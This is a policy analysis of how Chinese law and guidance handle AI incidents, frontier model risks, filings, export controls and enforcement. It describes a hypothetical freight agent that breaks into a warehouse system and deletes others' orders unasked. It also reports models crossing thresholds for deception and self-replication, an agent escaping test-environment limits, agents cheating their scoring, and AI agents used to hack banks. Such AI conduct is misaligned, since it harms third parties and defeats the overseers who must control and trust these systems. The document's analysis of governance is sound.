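MIIT's plan for data security in industry is an example of a more developed arrangement. It defines a data security incident as the tampering, destruction, leaking or illegal acquisition or use of data that harms security, the public interest or someone's rights. It divides incidents into four grades, with criteria in an annex, and puts a named leading group in charge. The Party's and State Council's texts mention no comparable government plan for AI. Such a plan would first have to define an AI incident, which is difficult if the definition is to cover both a model that deceives its testers and one that leaks a customer's address.

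#### What the legislature changed in November

The amendment to the Emergency Response Law changes Article 29, which covers planning. A duty that applied to government departments at the county level and above now applies only to those at the provincial level and above. The amendment took effect the same day, under a presidential order that Xi signed and Xinhua published.

Most of the changes to the other fourteen laws are similar. They reduce the plans that local authorities must write on subjects such as forests, islands and occupational disease, or replace the names of old environmental laws with that of the new Ecological and Environmental Code. The legislature did not add AI to the emergency law's categories, though someone who saw only the headline could easily think it had.

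### The duty to report a cybersecurity incident

The firmest requirements are in the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They bind anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes nearly every AI company. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* translates all fourteen articles.

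The CAC said it wanted to limit the damage from frequent incidents, fill in the details of existing laws and follow practice in places such as the United States, the European Union and India. It did not give AI as a reason. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main reporting duties were already in the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The new rules mostly specify how fast a company must report and to whom.

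In DLA Piper's (2025) translation, the definition of an incident covers harm to a network, system or its data caused by human factors, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware defects, or events beyond anyone's control. Harm caused by an AI agent can therefore qualify without proof that a person intended an attack.

Operators grade their own incidents using CAC guidelines, which are based on the national standard GB/T 20986 and explain the grades with examples. The deadlines apply only to incidents graded "relatively major" or higher, so a company has some reason to grade its incident as ordinary.

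| Who has the incident | First report | Deadline | Passed on to national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour | Within half an hour, for the two highest grades |
| Central government bodies and their institutions | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | Within 1 hour, for the two highest grades |
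| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Within 1 hour |

If the operator cannot yet explain the incident's causes or likely course, it may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must pass on important new findings immediately and report suspected crimes straight to the police. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident is resolved.

If a late, false or incomplete report leads to serious harm, the company and the managers responsible face heavier penalties. An operator that took proper precautions, reported in time and limited the damage may get a lighter penalty or none. This leniency is sensible because a company that expects punishment whether or not it reports would be tempted to say nothing.

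### An agent damages another company's system

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou sells an agent that arranges freight. A customer asks it to find space for an urgent shipment. The agent discovers that a warehouse company in Wuhan is full, exploits a flaw in its booking system and deletes other customers' orders to make room. Nobody told it to break in. Neither company runs critical infrastructure, and the damage is "relatively major".

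| Time | What happens or falls due | Missing AI-specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent deletes the orders | To detect and stop such an action within a set time |
| 10:00 | The warehouse company notices. Its four hours begin, and it must call the police at once if it suspects a crime | To find out whether an AI system was involved |
| 11:00 | The AI company finds the agent's actions in its logs | To tell the CAC or the warehouse company |
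| 14:00 | Deadline for the warehouse company's report to the cyberspace office of Hubei province | To identify the model, its permissions and whether it is still running |
| 15:00 | Latest time for the Hubei office to inform the national CAC | To warn other companies that use the agent |
| Next day | The warehouse company supplies the causes and other missing details | For the AI company to hand over its logs unasked |
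| Within 30 days of the end of the incident | Final report on causes, damage, liability and lessons | To share the lessons with other AI developers |

The victim's duties are clear throughout, but the AI company's are much less clear at 11:00. The rules apply to it in general because it provides services through a network in China. But they cover incidents that harm networks, systems or data, and its own are unharmed. It could argue that the incident happened in Wuhan and that the warehouse company should report it.

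A careful lawyer would probably advise the AI company to report anyway, because those who report face lighter penalties. Operators' contracts must also require firms that maintain their systems or protect them from attack to notify them of incidents, so the AI company would have to notify the warehouse company if the warehouse company had hired it for such work. Under the national emergency plan, any organization involved in an emergency is expected to contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities, but a few thousand lost bookings would hardly count as an emergency.

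The warehouse company may not know that it is dealing with an AI agent. Its report must cover possible attackers, their methods and the flaws they used, and in a ransomware case the sum demanded and the means of payment. None of the required items concerns AI. If the AI company says nothing, the CAC could receive a complete and punctual report and conclude that an unknown hacker had broken in.

How quickly the authorities hear of an incident depends on the target. If the agent had damaged a power company's control system, the police would have heard by 11:00 and, for a major incident, the national authorities by 11:30. The outcome matters more than the target. If the agent had broken in, looked around and left without harming anything, arguably neither company would have had to report it, although an engineer would learn nearly as much from that near miss as from the actual damage.

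Most of China's monitoring and emergency response measures do not cover attacks on foreign targets. In autumn 2026, attackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Officials there believe the attackers used Artex, a Chinese AI agent. Its developer said Artex was meant for security testing and made it closed-source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

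In the Korean case, unlike the freight agent case, a person seems to have directed the attacks; the security company CrowdStrike suspected a 26-year-old in China. It is again unclear who must tell the Chinese authorities, because the damaged networks were in South Korea and the CAC's rules cover operators within China. Publishing a program for others to run does not obviously make its developer a network operator either. The developer could stop releasing new versions but could not recall copies already downloaded.

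### Proposals still on paper

In March 2026 Miao Wei, the former head of MIIT, wrote an article in *People's Daily* proposing an emergency management mechanism for AI security, run jointly by several departments and tested in regular drills. According to AI Safety China, he also wanted international cooperation on problems such as cybercrime, because AI incidents cross borders. Miao sits on the standing committee of the national advisory body, so he could propose the mechanism to the leadership but had no authority to require it.

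Miao's other suggestion was a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI products under supervision and with some room for mistakes. Six months later, TC260 gave sandboxes a section in Framework 3.0. The sandbox proposal has advanced more easily than the emergency mechanism. Sandboxes were not a new idea, and they appeal to companies as well as regulators. An emergency mechanism requires ministries to share information and accept one another's instructions, and it has no visible benefit in a year without emergencies.

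The October 2026 opinions call for joint supervision across departments, which is close to what Miao wanted, but they do not mention an emergency body for AI or any drills. The general plan requires the national emergency commands and whoever drafts an emergency plan to schedule drills for it, and officials can face punishment for neglecting them. This requirement does not cover AI as long as nobody has to draft an emergency plan for it.

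A drill based on the freight agent would cost very little. It would need the AI company, the warehouse company, two provincial cyberspace offices, the police and the CAC. Early on, at about 11:00, someone would raise the awkward question of who had the authority to switch the agent off for all its other customers.

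## What frontier developers must do and what they do

At least seven Chinese companies make highly capable models and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that sees these models as a threat to the United States. China has nearly 1,000 large language models in total, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited by Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* A rule for the most capable models would therefore affect only a few developers. No such rule was in force by early December 2026, and the makers of the best models have much the same legal duties as a company that sells a homework app. Some of them do more about severe risks than the law requires, though they publish too little for outsiders to judge how much more.

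### Duties on paper

"Severe risks" in this table means help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Severe risks covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding rule | Offering a service to the public in China | None by name | Warning, order to correct, suspension; fines under other laws |
| Chatbot standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | Voluntary, but used in filings | Offering a service to the public in China | None | None of its own, though a bad result can hold up a filing |
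| Labelling rules and GB 45438 (2025) | Binding rule and standard | Making or spreading AI content online | None | Under other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Law | Running a network | Attacks on networks | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst content cases |
| Incident reporting rules (2025) | Binding rule | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Cyberattacks, after they happen | Heavier if a late or false report leads to serious harm |
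| Ethics review rules (April 2026) | Binding rule | An AI research or development project | Up to the reviewers | Under other laws |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Guidance | Use of an agent | "Loss of operational control" | None |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Use, intelligence and scale | All three | None |
| Draft export catalogue (October 2026) | Draft | Sending a listed technology abroad | Malicious code, discovery of software flaws | None until it takes effect |

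The instruments that deal with weapons or loss of control carry no penalties. Among severe risks, the instruments with penalties mainly address cyberattacks, and the duties they impose there concern a company's own network more than its model's abilities.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, so companies could still export the restricted ones if they complied with the rules. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit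 exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities.

Those last two items depend on what a system can do, so the draft comes closer to a capability trigger than any other Chinese text that might become binding. But a small specialized tool that finds software flaws could fall under it while a far more capable general model without that skill might not, so it isn't fully a frontier trigger. The ministries wanted to stop core technology from leaving China, and nothing in the proposal would require a developer to test a model before using it domestically.

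### One model, released twice

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model that is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software. In March it publishes the weights for download, with no chat page and no app. In May it puts the same model into a public chatbot.

Before March, the company needs an ethics committee to review the project. The committee could ask whether the model can break into computers, but no binding rule requires it to ask or sets a level of hacking ability at which work must stop.

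Offering the model for download adds very few duties. The 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public, so the company doesn't have to file with the CAC or run the standard's question tests. It must still protect its own network and report a serious break-in. A second company that downloads the model and builds a public service on it in China takes on a provider's duties. Someone who downloads it to search for weaknesses in a hospital's network has no filing duty, but criminal law applies to what he does with it.

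Most of the duties fall in May. The company must assess the chatbot's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) through its local office, because a public chatbot can influence opinion. In practice, the company tests the chatbot's answers against GB/T 45654. It also labels the chatbot's output and gives the app stores its labelling materials. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) requires it to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A company that only connects its own app to the filed model has the lighter task of registering with the local cyberspace office.

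None of these duties depends on capability, so a far less capable model would go through the same filing and face the same questions. Officials would learn a good deal about how the chatbot discusses Party history but nothing about whether it can hack a bank. If they objected in May, the weights would already have been public for two months, and any filter the company added to its chatbot would not affect the downloaded copies.

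The draft export catalogue could change the first step, because foreigners can also download the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exclude access through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send it requests. The Beijing company would have to find out whether publishing its weights counted as an export. If it did, the reason would be the model's flaw-finding skill, making this a rare case of a duty that depends on capability.

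The API exemption has some merit on safety grounds, because a company that runs the model itself can watch what customers ask for and cut them off, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. The exemption still looks strange if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a foreign criminal could send requests to the model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the opposite order, launching the model on 16 July 2026 and uploading the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Eleven days of public use gave Moonshot some chance to notice problems before the release became irreversible. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so it won't run on an ordinary computer. That does more to prevent casual misuse by individuals than misuse by a criminal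 group that can rent servers.

### What regulators punish

Compliance with the filing system is widespread and growing. By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the CAC and registered 955 apps that draw on a filed model, up from 988 and 598 four months earlier, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The system is mostly taking in more products built on existing models, and these apps account for most of the acceleration. Local offices registered 68 of them in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October, based on adding the figures in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's own notice. New filings of services rose only from 120 to 133 per two months.

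The CAC also runs campaigns, in which local offices and platforms remove one type of violation over a few months. It has held two on AI, the second in two phases. All the figures below are minimums.

| Campaign | AI products, websites and apps | Items removed | Accounts penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
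| 2026, second phase, to early September | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) describes a campaign against face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels. Much of the 2025 campaign seems to have happened in Shanghai. Eight days before Xinhua published the national totals, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that the city alone had dealt with more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. Several of the largest content platforms are based there, which may explain the concentration, but local offices may also have counted differently. The totals are better evidence of enforcement effort than of how common violations were.

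In 2026 the CAC widened its targets. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) says that inspectors would also check whether large models were properly registered and had safety reviews. The first phase concentrated on unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned data and missing labels, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Regulators also took down nine open-source datasets, so they can act against material that developers share freely, though the account doesn't mention the removal of any open-weight model.

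The second phase was about content. National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reprints seven groups of cases. People had used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* with lurid new plots, invent disaster scenes, make public figures kiss, and run fake accounts that behaved like real users. One group concerned products, including agents whose profiles and conversations contained pornography. Providers that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Xinhua's English account, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), gives only the second phase's totals, so a foreign reader could easily think the campaign was half its real size.

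Some of the work the CAC praised in the first phase is closer to severe risk. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, was praised for detecting and blocking people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) was praised for checking long conversations in which a user's intention changes halfway, a common way of getting around a model's safeguards. The companies had their own reasons to do these things, but the examples show that a content campaign can also encourage useful defences.

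The best evidence on individual penalties is a list of ten typical cases that the CAC published in September 2026. Two concern AI services. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image generator inside WeChat without visible or hidden labels and without a safety assessment, and regulators ordered it offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models, also without an assessment. The authorities warned the company, ordered it to correct the fault, and dealt strictly with the people responsible. The notice mentions fines in several of the ordinary data and hacking cases on the list, but not in either AI case.

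Both AI cases involve small operators that skipped a procedure. They are weak evidence of how the CAC would treat Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the published cases were chosen for their educational value, so the most sensitive ones may be missing. But none of the published figures or cases concerns a developer that failed to test for dangerous abilities, as one would expect when no rule requires such tests.

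### What companies promise

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Five more companies signed an updated version, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The signatories promised to set up safety teams, attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and invest in frontier safety research.

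The commitments usefully address matters that the binding rules leave out, but a company can keep most of its promises without telling anyone what it found. A few superficial questions count as red-teaming, as does testing that discovers a model gives serious help with a pathogen. The commitments also set no common level of danger at which a developer must delay a release.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to supply such levels in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework sets two kinds of threshold, based on where a model would run, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. A yellow line is an early warning, after which the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a developer that reaches it should suspend development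 or release.

For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework suggests measuring how close a model is to this line with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as reading protocols and DNA sequences. These tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they measure the risk indirectly. A person who can recite a protocol may still fail in the lab, so a model's score is a rough guide to how much it would help them.

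The laboratory's researchers then tested recent Chinese and foreign models against the thresholds in seven areas, including hacking, biology and chemistry, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models did for deception or self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are far better at hacking in particular.

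The framework was offered as a non-binding example for developers to adopt. It gives the most complete Chinese answer on when to stop.

### What companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows roughly what a useful disclosure contains. It compares companies by the dangers they tested for, the benchmarks they used, the results they reported, and whether they ran their final tests on the version they released. This last comparison matters because a developer can test a cautious early version, train it further, and release the changed model.

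DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skill, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but it did not publish the tests. Although it is good news that the company ran them, outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were without seeing the design or results, and a Chinese regulator could not use them as a starting point for setting a threshold.

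Independent testers have filled some of the gap. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The platform's builders argue that companies' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. The platform tests all the models the same way and repeats the tests to track changes over time.

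In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported mixed results from the platform, with safeguards against misuse improving but safety against loss of control stagnating. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from changes in the testing, because Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, but the best models' abilities had also grown quickly over those months. The figures cover American as well as Chinese developers, so they do not show that Chinese companies are unusually careless.

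The most detailed account of a single Chinese model comes from the American government. On 8 July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release three weeks earlier. The model's hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

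CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and Chinese officials had complained about fabricated test reports. But a state-affiliated Chinese think tank reached a similar conclusion about Chinese coding models, if Concordia AI's summary is right. The think tank's tests found that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The findings are harder to dismiss because the two testers have opposing interests. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around the limits of a test environment, The Straits Times reported.

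Developers changed their behaviour somewhat in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot took steps to curb Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance created a new safety department. DeepSeek worked on ways to stop agents from cheating on their own scoring. No binding rule required any of this. Z.ai and MiniMax also had to describe their business to investors when they listed on the stock market, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* treats their filings as a new source on how developers talk about safety. However, a prospectus focuses on what might hurt the share price, so it may give little space to the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen.

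### Why the severe risks stay in guidance

Analysts in 2026 offered several explanations for why Chinese officials write about catastrophic risk in frameworks and leave it out of the duties.

The most obvious benefit of open release is growth. Graham Webster of DigiChina, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He weighs the risk against the benefits, saying that open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may earn China some goodwill while American companies keep even their older models closed. Open release also has a safety benefit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

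The evidence for this explanation is good. The day after K3 came out, Xi urged his Shanghai audience to encourage open source, and the numerical targets of AI Plus are all for adoption. The softening of the April rules on AI companions, which AI Safety in China had expected, also supports it.

But growth cannot be the whole explanation, because it has not stopped the state from regulating. An official from the China Internet Network Information Center counted around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Companies with hundreds of millions of users pay for labels, filters and filings. Requiring seven or so developers to test whether their best models can help with weapons would cost the economy much less. Growth does explain a reluctance to *delay* those models, which are the ones competing with American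 laboratories.

Others say officials don't need a frontier rule because they can call in the few companies that matter and pressure them informally. There is evidence that they do. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, led by the Ministry of Commerce from June 2026 onwards, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China discussed the same reports and mentioned possible limits on sending model weights and training data abroad. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk describes the government's posture as "let it rip until the danger becomes concrete", and adds that the Party has rarely hesitated to intervene once it feels threatened.

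This is hard to test because successful pressure leaves no document. Z.ai may have staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of such pressure, out of its own caution, or to sell access before giving the model away. The only set of talks that became public concerned foreigners getting hold of Chinese technology. Four months after those informal talks began, the ministries published a draft catalogue, which suggests that officials want written rules once they consider a subject important enough. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights during the talks.

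A third group of analysts doubts that China could enforce a frontier rule yet, because it lacks reliable tests. According to the ChinaTalk comment, the discussion it responds to raised this possibility for models with dangerous hacking skills. Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that MIIT's research centre had complained about existing frameworks, and that complaint gives the idea some support.

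China has tests for frontier AI risks, but no rule requiring developers to submit their most capable models to them and no agreed score at which a model would be held back. In February 2026 CAICT, a state-linked institute, released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, with a new section on frontier safety that covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far. ChinAI reports that CAICT then invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, which are voluntary.

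Limited capacity may explain why there is no approval system, in which inspectors would have to certify a model as safe, but not why developers have no duty to disclose. A regulator could order the developers of the best models to publish their tests for hacking, biology and loss of control even if it couldn't run the tests itself. California's law already requires large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks.

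The most optimistic explanation is that the gap is temporary, with guidance coming first, then standards, then law once regulators know what works. The Jamestown Foundation's article points to signs that Beijing is moving towards risk tiers for open-weight models. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that when a Chinese company produces a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos 5, Beijing will need to add little to its existing compliance system.

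Emotional dependence went from TC260's guidance to binding rules in only seven months, while uncontrollable AI had led to no duty after 27 months. The sequence could still be deliberate, since the second subject is much harder and the NDRC has now promised a general AI law, but that theory needs some sign of the next step. Concordia AI's February newsletter suggests watching whether and when TC260's new working group on AI safety publishes an updated system of standards. If those standards include tests for dangerous abilities and the CAC asks for the results in filings, the sequence will look deliberate. If they add more tests of content, growth will be the better explanation.

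Hogue-Spears is right that much of the regulatory infrastructure already exists. The CAC has a registry, local offices and a standard set of tests that companies already run, so it could add questions on weapons and hacking to GB/T 45654 without waiting for a new law. But these checks apply before the launch of a public service, so the Beijing company in the example would face them in May, two months after releasing its weights.
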